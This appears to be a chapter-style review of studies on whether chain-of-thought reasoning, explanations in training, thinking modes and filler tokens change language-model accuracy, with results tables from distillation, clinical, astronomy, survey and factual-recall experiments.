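If only the relevant words matter, a model might not need to write them before it answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this in distillation, where a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions with the correct answers, and it wrote explanations. They then trained three students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three sets of commonsense and science questions. Some students learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write the explanation before or after it.

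The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel, in that order.

| Student | Answers only | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.1 / 60.2 / 59.1 | 67.2 / 69.7 / 66.3 | 70.9 / 70.3 / 71.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.8 / 56.8 / 76.8 | 70.8 / 63.5 / 80.0 | 72.6 / 72.5 / 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5 / 58.2 / 73.4 | 70.6 / 65.9 / 74.9 | 72.6 / 68.9 / 78.2 |

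Training on explanations improved every student model on every set of questions. The average gain was about 5 points when the explanation came before the answer and about 8 points when it came after, and putting the answer first did better in all nine comparisons. A student trained that way answers before it explains, so a user can cut off the explanation without changing the answer. The student had learned something from the explanations during training that it could later use to answer directly.

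Without the answer-first students, the comparison would have shown a gain from explanations in all nine cases, which could easily have misled readers into thinking that the students answered better because they reasoned first.

Wadhwa and colleagues then scrambled the words of the training explanations. Accuracy fell by at most 3 points if the explanation came after the answer, but by between 25 and 54 points if it came first. In that case, the student also has to write scrambled text before it can answer, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that students had relied on the logic of the original explanations. Gemma-2B got only 20.5% right on QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many of the words with a mask symbol, students that had to explain first often wrote mask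 symbols until they ran out of space.

The researchers used a student's gradients, which show how strongly each word influences the answer, to pick the 15 most important tokens from explanations that averaged 36 tokens. For example, one explanation says that a bodybuilder can probably throw a baseball faster than a nerd because bodybuilders are typically stronger. Its shortened list included "strength", "throw", "baseball" and "faster". Students trained with such lists placed after the answer did about as well as those trained on full explanations, even when the lists were scrambled. Lists of words that merely resembled the answer brought almost no benefit. The improvement seems to come from words that connect the question to the answer, whether or not they form an argument.

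This result is hard to reconcile with e-SNLI, where learning to explain after the label had no effect on accuracy. Camburu and colleagues had over half a million training pairs, while Wadhwa and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 questions in CommonsenseQA and about 5,000 in OpenBookQA, so each of their explanations may have helped more. The teacher model Wadhwa and colleagues used was also much larger than the students and could pass on facts about the world. Sentence pairs like those in SNLI seldom require such facts, and Kunz and colleagues found that even human explanations of them almost never add any.

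### Evidence that explaining helps

Researchers have also reported benefits that seem to count against the doubt. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021), by Li, Tao and colleagues, makes the clearest claim in its title. Their system, PEGNET, has a classifier that picks the answer and a separate generator that writes an explanation. During training, an extra term in the objective pulls the classifier's predictions towards predictions computed from the generator. PEGNET answered 62.8% of questions from Chinese medical exams correctly with that term and 58.7% without it.

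But PEGNET's classifier predicts from the question, the options and passages retrieved from medical sources, not from the generated explanation, so any benefit from the explanations came during training. PEGNET is therefore further, though weak, evidence that explanations help as a training signal. The difference amounts to ten of the 242 test questions, and the researchers say their improvements are not statistically significant. PEGNET also did well against published systems on e-SNLI and CoS-E, but it used a different and often larger classifier, so it is hard to attribute those results to the explanations.

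Explanations might also teach a model to rely on better evidence, as Camburu and colleagues had hoped, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Ross, Peters and Marasović (*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) tested this with six models of 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model either on labels alone or on labels followed by human explanations, then tested it on hard questions, where accidental clues such as "sleeping" point to the wrong label.

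The results depended on the model and the amount of training data. On the hard sentence-pair questions, training on explanations gained GPT2-medium 3.6 points when it had 1,000 training examples, but lost it 1.4 points when it had 50,000. T5-base lost 4.6 points even with 1,000 examples on HANS, a set of pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. On ordinary SNLI test questions, explanations raised or lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The gains with little data count in favour of explanations, since data is often scarce. But these models, too, gave the label first, so the gains came from training on explanations and not from explaining before answering.

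### More explanations or more labels?

An explanation takes more work to write than a label, so even a real gain may not justify the effort. In the medical exam experiment, Li and colleagues had 2,172 training questions with explanations and another 17,629 with answers only. Adding the second group raised the classifier from 58.7% to 69.0% without any explanations. PEGNET, which also used the explanations, reached 70.7%, so the gain from explanations shrank from about four points to less than two. But the second group was about eight times as large as the first, so this is not an even comparison of labels and explanations.

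Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, compared adding human explanations to the training data with adding the same number of labelled reports. The models had to identify from a pathology report where in the body a cancer began, choosing from 69 sites. Specialists had highlighted the passages that justified the diagnosis, usually a dozen or so words from a report of several hundred. The researchers trained models on 87,252 reports, then added either 96,679 of these highlights, each as a separate training example, or 96,679 more labelled reports. The models had no highlights at test time.

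They tested a standard model for long clinical texts and a version of it with an extra mechanism for attending to phrases. They measured accuracy and macro-averaged F1, which gives rare and common cancer sites equal weight.

| Training data | Standard model: accuracy / F1 | Phrase model: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% / 0.567 | 90.0% / 0.597 |
| Reports and highlights | 88.8% / 0.571 | 90.4% / 0.617 |
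| Reports and more reports | 90.3% / 0.611 | 90.8% / 0.625 |

Both models scored higher on both measures with more reports than with highlights. For the phrase model, the difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. The highlights came from reports already in the training set, whereas each new report added new text and often a new patient. When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites, overall performance generally fell.

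These highlights are excerpts, so the experiment doesn't show how written reasons would have affected the results. An equal number of examples also doesn't mean an equal amount of text or work, since a full report is more than 40 times as long as a typical highlight. Metzner and colleagues still recommend that anyone who mainly wants accuracy have annotators label more reports rather than explain existing labels.

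## On which tasks does explaining first raise or lower accuracy?

Those experiments needed thousands of explanations written by people. Large language models made most of that work unnecessary, because a user can put a few worked examples in the prompt or just ask for reasons. Later, reasoning models began to reason before answering without being asked.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, usually called thinking, even without being asked, so asking it for steps only adds to that. To measure how thinking affects accuracy, an experimenter has to compare the model with thinking turned on and off.

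### Early results with worked examples

Ye and Durrett compared explaining before the answer with explaining after it on four models, all from 2022 or earlier. Besides their synthetic puzzles, they used sentence pairs from e-SNLI and a hard version of HotpotQA, in which each question requires facts from two paragraphs and comes with two misleading ones. The table shows how many points accuracy changed compared with worked examples that had no explanations. The first number in each cell is for explaining before the answer, and the second is for explaining after it.

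| Model | Puzzles | Two-paragraph questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 / −0.3 | +2.9 / −6.4 | −4.7 / −0.6 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 / +1.8 | +5.0 / −0.4 | −2.9 / +5.4 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 / −1.2 | +5.0 / −1.7 | −15.0 / +2.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 / +9.1 | +4.7 / −0.5 | +6.5 / +0.3 |

Accuracy improved with every model only on the two-paragraph questions, and only when the explanation came first. The gains are small for a test of 250 questions, and accuracy also varied by several points with the choice of worked examples. Still, an intermediate result should be useful for these questions. For example, one asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has, so the model first has to identify the manga.

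InstructGPT first correctly named the series, "Seito Shokun!". It then wrote that the series had 64 chapters, a number that belonged to a different series in the prompt, and gave 64 as its answer. Writing out the steps helped on average, but it also gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

Three of the four models did worse on sentence pairs when they explained first. Ye and Durrett pointed out that earlier papers had found their large gains on tasks that resemble computer programs, such as adding long numbers, and that questions about a text are different.

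### Where step-by-step prompts helped

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, checked whether that difference held across the literature. They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gains were as follows:

| Kind of task | Gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
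| Symbolic and algorithmic, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

Researchers probably publish successes more readily than failures, so the true average for "everything else" may be even lower.

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets. The models are now old, and none of the tests relied on a reasoning model's own thinking. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 41.6 points on the competition problems in MATH. Accuracy hardly changed on questions about everyday situations, on reading comprehension or on the science questions in ARC. Worked examples in the prompt made little difference to this pattern.

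Their best-known result concerns MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. On the other questions, chain of thought and direct answering were almost equally accurate.

This test classifies questions partly by what the model wrote. A question about economics counts as mathematical if the model sets up an equation to answer it. The result therefore links the gains to writing equations, which is slightly different from showing that only mathematics questions benefit.

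Explaining first also helped on some tasks that test knowledge, everyday reasoning and what Sprague and colleagues call soft reasoning. They tested 182 combinations of model and dataset in these categories. The gain was statistically significant in 59 of them, even with a very strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, accounted for 26 of the 59.

Ten models also improved on StrategyQA, which asks questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To answer, a model has to compare when Aristotle lived with when laptops appeared, and few texts mention both. Six models improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries where the culprit must have had a motive, the means and an opportunity. In the published experiments, accuracy also rose on a set of moral questions from MMLU, probably because each one asks for two separate judgements and a single answer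 that combines them.

These exceptions fit the idea that writing helps when an answer depends on several smaller ones. MuSiQue fits it less well, because its questions also require several connected facts, yet chain of thought brought no overall improvement there. The number of steps in a question may matter less than whether a model has trouble doing them in one pass.

Sprague and colleagues also tested what the steps contribute. In one arithmetic problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. To find Kelly's number, a model has to set up the equation 1.2 × n = 48 and solve it to get 40. The researchers had models write the setup for each problem as a plan, in the form of a short program or, for logic problems, logical formulas. The models then either answered immediately or worked through the plan in steps. In a third version, the researchers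 gave the plan to software that could execute it exactly.

For many models and datasets, a plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain. Working through the plan in steps usually helped more, and using the outside software generally helped even more. A plan is the part of the text most like an explanation, since it describes how the quantities are related and why a calculation is appropriate. The result therefore somewhat supports the suspicion that most of the gain comes from intermediate results, although a model can't calculate them without some kind of plan.

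### Asking reasoning models for steps

By 2025, people were still recommending that models be asked to think step by step, including models that already did so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this advice in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly.

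The five ordinary models gained between 4.4 and 13.5 points on average, though the smallest gain, for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The request also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer.

These results show that asking reasoning models for more thinking helped little, which is useful for deciding what to put in a prompt. They don't measure what thinking contributes, because the direct-answer instruction didn't turn off the models' thinking.

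Even for the ordinary models, the instruction to answer directly may have lowered accuracy. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, most models wrote a few steps before answering. Users may therefore get much of the benefit of "Think step by step" without asking for it, as long as they don't tell the model to answer directly.

Repeating each question 25 times also showed how consistent the answers were. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points when it wrote out steps. In an invented example, a model that answers directly gets one question right 25 times and another 5 times. With steps, it gets them right 24 and 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but it no longer gets either question right every time. Someone who needs the same correct answer every time might reasonably prefer the model without steps.

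### Turning thinking on and off

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes directly on 1,500 alerts from a telescope survey that looks for changes in the night sky. For each alert, a model saw three small images and a list of measurements, and had to classify the alert as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of some galaxies), a variable star, an asteroid or a false alarm. There were 300 alerts of each kind.

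Thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 48.9% to 60.6%, GPT-5.4's from 43.7% to 51.1%, and that of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, from 35.0% to 44.3%. These are substantial gains on a task that doesn't look like mathematics. Even with thinking off, each model had to write down its main evidence, its interpretation and an alternative before it gave a label, so a comparison with an immediate answer might give different results.

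The averages hide very different changes in the individual classes:

| Correct answer | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova | +4.3 | +24.3 | −38.7 |
| Active galactic nucleus | +1.3 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Variable star | −4.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| Asteroid | +54.0 | −5.3 | +63.7 |
| False alarm | +3.7 | +14.7 | +22.3 |
| All alerts | +11.7 | +7.4 | +9.3 |

More than 90% of Claude's gain came from asteroids. Without thinking, it recognised only 3% of them. Recognising an asteroid takes some inference. In one case, the telescope had covered the same spot 1,503 times but detected something there only once, and the spot had no obvious star or galaxy. The object had probably moved on, and GPT-5.4 in thinking mode correctly called it an asteroid.

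Qwen became much better at recognising asteroids and much worse at recognising supernovae, so thinking seems to have changed which labels it favoured as well as how well it judged the evidence. The total effect therefore depends on the mix of alerts. Real alerts are not evenly divided among the classes, and an astronomer who saw few asteroids would gain much less than 11.7 points from Claude's thinking.

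The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, lost 13.9 points with thinking on. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that small models can't use thinking well on this task. But they note that its output was cut off, and only 317 of its 1,500 answers were usable. With each class weighted equally, the usable answers were about 24% correct with thinking and 25% without. The model lost points mainly because it didn't finish. That is a problem for a user, but it isn't evidence that reasoning led the model to worse labels.

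A medium-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B, gained only 1.2 points, and 967 of its answers with thinking were usable. Calculated in the same way, its accuracy rose from 25% to 39%. The true gain is uncertain because the model may have finished mostly on the easier alerts. Still, the claim that thinking helps larger models more depends partly on which models completed their answers.

Chen and colleagues also had some models look again at 35 alerts on which they had reported low confidence. Each model saw its own first explanation and answer, but not the correct label. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking off went from 37% to 80% correct, and all its correct answers stayed correct. It had first called one supernova an active galactic nucleus because the source had stayed visible for 19 days. On the second attempt, it gave more weight to the source's slight offset from the centre of a galaxy.

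GPT-5.4 with thinking off gained only 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained none. Even Claude's improvement is hard to attribute to the first explanation, because no model got a second attempt without seeing it. The instruction to review the evidence critically might have produced the improvement by itself.

Thinking first changed accuracy much less when models predicted how people answer surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three open models information about 500 participants in a long-running German survey and had them predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. Averaged over the different ways of presenting the information, thinking changed each model's accuracy by at most 2 points. Under individual ways of presenting it, thinking changed accuracy by up to about 5 points, with gains for some models and losses for others.

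Part of the reason may be how accuracy was measured. On a scale from 1 to 7, a model that predicts 6 when the person answered 5 gets 83% of the credit. One model reached about 65% accuracy with no information about the person, presumably by giving the answers most people would give. This leaves less room for reasoning about an individual to improve accuracy.

Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore also measured how well the models could tell which people would give higher answers than others. With thinking, the correlation with the real answers rose by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, and fell by a statistically insignificant 0.015 for Ministral 3. The thinking versions of Qwen and Ministral were trained separately, so some of these differences may come from that training. Thinking also made predictions 3 to 21 times slower.

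Reasoning models also benefit from thinking first on questions about single facts, even though these need no calculation and have no obvious intermediate steps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking recovers many facts that a model has stored but fails to give when it answers directly. In the papers that Sprague and colleagues counted, however, knowledge questions were among the many tasks that gained almost nothing from step-by-step prompts. The rule that only mathematics benefits was therefore roughly right for prompts in 2024, but it is too narrow for reasoning models.

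### Losses on clinical text

The largest study to find that explaining first lowers accuracy is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing patients, extracting information from their records and answering questions. The study compared prompts for only the final answer with prompts for a step-by-step solution first.

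Asking for steps lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point and none gained more than 2.2. Wu and colleagues tested four rewordings of the prompts on four models and got similar results.

The scores of the reasoning models in the study suggest that chain of thought doesn't always fail on these tasks, although the title suggests that it fails in general. Wu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. They don't compare the two modes, but the differences can be calculated from their scores. In the table, the "thinking" column gives the change from turning thinking on when the prompt asks only for an answer. The other columns give the change from asking for steps.

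| Qwen3 model | Thinking | Request for steps, thinking off | Request for steps, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | +5.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 8B | +6.1 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| 14B | +3.4 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| 32B | +1.7 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
| 30B-A3B | +4.7 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| 235B-A22B | +2.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Thinking raised the score of all six models, while asking for steps lowered it in 11 of 12 cases. The names of the conditions suggest that the instruction to give only the final answer left the thinking mode intact. If so, a chain of thought can help with clinical text, and the harm came from also asking for a written solution. The two smallest models gained the most from thinking, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found in astronomy.

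Wu and colleagues examined the written explanations to find out why accuracy fell. They sorted each model's answers by the length of the explanation and compared them with direct answers to the same questions. Models lost more accuracy when their explanations were longer. They lost less when the explanation mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's text. Explanations that led to wrong answers contained more numbers and abbreviations.

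This suggests that mistakes build up in long explanations, or that models stray from the record as they write. But the length and content of each explanation came from the model, not the experiment. A model may write more when a record is confusing, and confusing records may also be the easiest to misread when working step by step. Comparing the same questions under both prompts controls for how hard they are to answer directly, but not for how hard they are to explain. Testing the proposed cause would require making a model write shorter or longer explanations of the same record.

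Wu and colleagues also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for errors in the explanations for three difficult tasks. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. A clinical expert who checked a sample mostly agreed with its findings, and noticed that some explanations treated a patient's past conditions as current, which could easily change a diagnosis. The researchers didn't test whether correcting the errors would improve the answers, so it's unclear how many of the losses in accuracy they caused.

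Some of the lost points may come from scoring or answer format rather than reasoning. The average score combines accuracy with how completely a model extracts information and how closely its wording matches a reference text. Some models also failed to give a valid answer more than 10% of the time when they had to write steps. As in the astronomy experiment, an answer that a scoring program can't read may count as a failure even if the reasoning was sound.

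### Explanations that don't suit the task

Huang and colleagues blamed the kind of explanation used in the film review experiment. They believe that scores for individual words can't represent the reasoning needed to judge a review, so a model that has to base its label on them will do worse. In one of their examples, the review says it is never a good sign when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" a score of 0.8, "sign" 0.6 and "never" −0.5. These scores don't reflect that "never" reverses the meaning of the whole phrase.

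The scores for that review add up to a positive number, but ChatGPT correctly labelled it negative, so it evidently didn't just add up its scores. Huang and colleagues present their account as a belief, and they didn't test it by asking for a more suitable kind of explanation, such as a sentence about what the reviewer meant.

In another version of their experiment, ChatGPT only had to name the most important words as its explanation. It labelled 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave only a label, 83% when it named the words after the label, and 80% when it named them first. Accuracy therefore fell by 9 points when the words came after the label and by 12 when they came first. This again suggests that being asked for an explanation lowered accuracy more than writing one before the label did, though both versions used the same 100 reviews.

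In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for losses in accuracy by choosing tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse. They found that chain of thought can lower a model's accuracy on such tasks too. Human psychology may therefore help to predict where a model will lose accuracy. The causes may differ, though, because people have limits of memory and attention that a language model doesn't have, or has in a different form.

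The proposed cause of the gains in accuracy is better tested than the proposed causes of the losses. Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation and showed that writing out the calculation helps. For the losses, researchers have mostly described what bad explanations look like, and in several cases the prompt or an unfinished answer accounts for part of the drop in accuracy.

The table gives the main results in percentage points. "Prompt" means the experimenter asked for an explanation, and "thinking" means the experimenter turned on a reasoning model's own chain of thought. Results marked "older" come from models released before 2025.

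| Task | Comparison | Direction | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic (older) | Prompt | Up | +14.2, +12.3 and +6.9 on average | Sprague and colleagues |
| Other tasks (older) | Prompt | Almost flat | +0.7 on average | Sprague and colleagues |
| Questions about two paragraphs (older) | Prompt | Up | +2.9 to +5.0 | Ye and Durrett |
| Sentence pairs (older) | Prompt | Mostly down | −15.0 to +6.5 | Ye and Durrett |
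| Film reviews, scoring every word (older) | Prompt | Down | −7 | Huang and colleagues |
| Difficult science questions, ordinary models (older) | Prompt | Up | +4.4 to +13.5 | Meincke and colleagues |
| Difficult science questions, reasoning models | Prompt added to thinking | Mixed | −3.3 to +3.1 | Meincke and colleagues |
| Clinical text, 95 models | Prompt | Mostly down | Lower for 82 models, at most +2.2 for the rest | Wu and colleagues |
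| Clinical text, six Qwen3 models | Thinking | Up | +1.7 to +6.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Astronomical alerts, three large models | Thinking | Up | +7.4 to +11.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| Astronomical alerts, 4B model | Thinking | Down | −13.9, mostly from unfinished answers | Chen and colleagues |
| Survey answers | Thinking | Almost flat | At most 2 either way | Kinzinger and Hartmann |

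## Does the gain come from the words or from the extra computation?

Thinking first helps reasoning models answer questions about single facts, even though these questions have no steps to work through. So breaking a problem into parts is probably not the only way a chain of thought helps. Another possible explanation is that the extra tokens help regardless of what they mean. Each token before the answer gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. If this were the whole explanation, meaningless text would help just as much, and the content effect would be zero.

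In theory, filler tokens such as a row of dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but don't add steps that build on earlier ones. They could therefore help with a task that splits into many small parts, but not with one that needs a long series of steps, each depending on the last.

### Three substitutes for a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the method and also tested whether the extra computation explains the gain. In one of its problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Answering directly, the model output 27. When the prompt contained a worked example with steps, the model produced the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which gave the right answer. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, such examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models.

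The researchers then replaced the steps with something else, using two large Google models of the time:

- **An equation.** The model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped little on GSM8K, although it did help on easier problems with one or two steps.
- **Dots.** The model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters. It did about as well as when it answered directly.
- **Reasoning after the answer.** This too was about as accurate as direct answering.

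The third result suggests that the worked examples didn't help just by reminding the model of what it knew, because they were still in the prompt. It also differs from Ye and Durrett's result on puzzles, where most of the gain appeared even when the explanation came after the answer.

The dots are weaker evidence than they seem, because they matched the length of the equation, not the chain of thought. In the apples problem, "23 - 20 + 6 = 9" has 15 characters, while the full solution has more than 30 words and symbols, so the dots may have allowed the model much less computation. A year later, Lanham and colleagues also found no benefit from filler, but again in models that are now old.

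The equation test suggests that the words matter, at least on harder problems. But a chain of thought also lets the model work in stages. It can find that 3 apples are left before it considers the 6 new ones, whereas it has to set up a single equation all at once. The test can't separate the benefit of the words from the benefit of working in stages.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

A network might be able to use filler but never have learned how. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) demonstrated this by training a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of numbers and must output whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

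For lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered directly, which is close to guessing on this data. With dots before the answer, it was right 100% of the time. For lists of six numbers, it could learn the task without dots.

Dots can help here because the puzzle splits into independent parts that the model can work on at the same time. In one layer, it can add up a different pair of numbers at each dot. In the next, it can check at each dot whether a third number completes the sum. At the answer position, it then only has to combine these results to see whether there was a match at any dot.

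But the model learned this only from a special mixture of training data, in which half the examples had the sums of the pairs written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When later steps in the written examples depended on earlier ones, as in most human explanations, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

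### Filler in recent models

Many large models now benefit from filler without special training. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added as filler between the question and the answer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested open models on short questions with a hidden intermediate value, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. In both experiments, the models had to answer without a chain of thought, and the worked examples in the prompt also contained filler. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

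| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | A fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31 | 61 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18 | 36 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8 | 57.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
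| Gemini 3 Flash | Nested arithmetic | 51.0 | 61.7 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6 | 69.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2 | 39.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |

The systems of equations need not contradict the theory, even though each value depends on the one before. In a shortened example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. That takes only four operations, which a large model can fit into one pass.

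Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 points, not counting a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, which they warn may not be real. The model often ignored its instructions and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

The gains also depend heavily on the filler and the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including digits of pi and names of animals. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 lowered its multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt had ten. With Qwen3.5-397B, animal names reduced accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. So filler can change how a model responds as well as how much it computes.

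### Does the model use filler to work on the question?

Filler helps more after the question than before it, which suggests that it does more than signal that the question deserves care. At multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8% right without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. Removing the sentence in the prompt that explained the filler made no difference. Brauer and colleagues found no gain on their tasks when the filler came first.

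They also have more direct evidence. Using pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, they copied the model's internal state at the dots from one question into its run on the other. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the question the state came from 13% of the time. So the dots held information about a particular question, and the model sometimes used it.

One result from Baherwani and colleagues suggests that filler can raise accuracy for reasons other than extra computation. Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of multiplications right without filler or worked examples, and 60.9% with a row of numbers as filler before the answer. When the researchers prevented the model from using any earlier text, including the question, at the positions of those numbers, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have used those positions to work on the question, so the gain must have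 had another cause. The researchers suggest that the filler may have shifted the model's attention or the position of its answer.

This gain was less than four points in one model, so it doesn't outweigh the evidence from the other experiments. But it means that a gain from meaningless text doesn't necessarily come from extra computation about the question.

### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

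Arithmetic is a fairly easy test of the rival account, because extra computation is obviously useful there. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested it on factual questions, using 1,000 difficult questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are generated from templates. They turned thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, without web search.

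Each model answered every question up to 100 times. The researchers measured accuracy on a single attempt and the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Thinking raised both measures for every model on both question sets. The gain was often larger with more attempts, so thinking not only made the models more consistent but also produced correct answers that they almost never gave without it.

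About 90% of the SimpleQA questions ask for a single fact. The rest need several facts or some reasoning. Thinking helped no more on these than on the single-fact questions, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison. Breaking down complex questions can't account for most of the gain, because so few of the questions are complex.

#### Replacing the thinking with meaningless text

To test the effect of extra computation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with this text on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

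Some of that gain might come from the thinking mode itself, if the model had more training in that mode. The researchers therefore also tried the sentence only once. The repeated version did consistently better, and the two versions differed only in length.

In one case, the question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, the model answered 2019. With thinking on, it repeated the question, planned a web search it couldn't carry out, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long meaningless text, but got the year wrong after the short one.

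On SimpleQA, performance rose as the researchers lengthened the meaningless text to about 2,000 tokens, then fell as they extended it to about 16,000. Meaningless text did worse than real thinking at every length tested.

#### Keeping only the facts

The model's thinking on these questions consisted mostly of possible answers, descriptions of searches and related facts, and seldom contained a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, as thinking of one word can bring related words to a person's mind. They call this factual priming.

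To test this, they used a language model to list the facts in the thinking, then removed any that restated the question or directly gave the answer. Gemini then answered either with the list in place of its thinking, or with thinking off and the list in its prompt. It did considerably better both ways than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, Gemini did as well with the list in place of its thinking as with the full thinking, although the list was much shorter.

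For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

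The facts on such a list are relevant content, but they aren't reasons. Who the first nine kings were doesn't explain why Birendra was the tenth. Wadhwa and colleagues' lists of connecting words worked in much the same way in training.

The test may overstate the benefit of related facts, because the researchers removed a mention of the right answer only if it was explicitly given as the answer to the question. A list could still name the right person as one of several candidates, which would be a mild form of label leakage.

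#### When the facts are false

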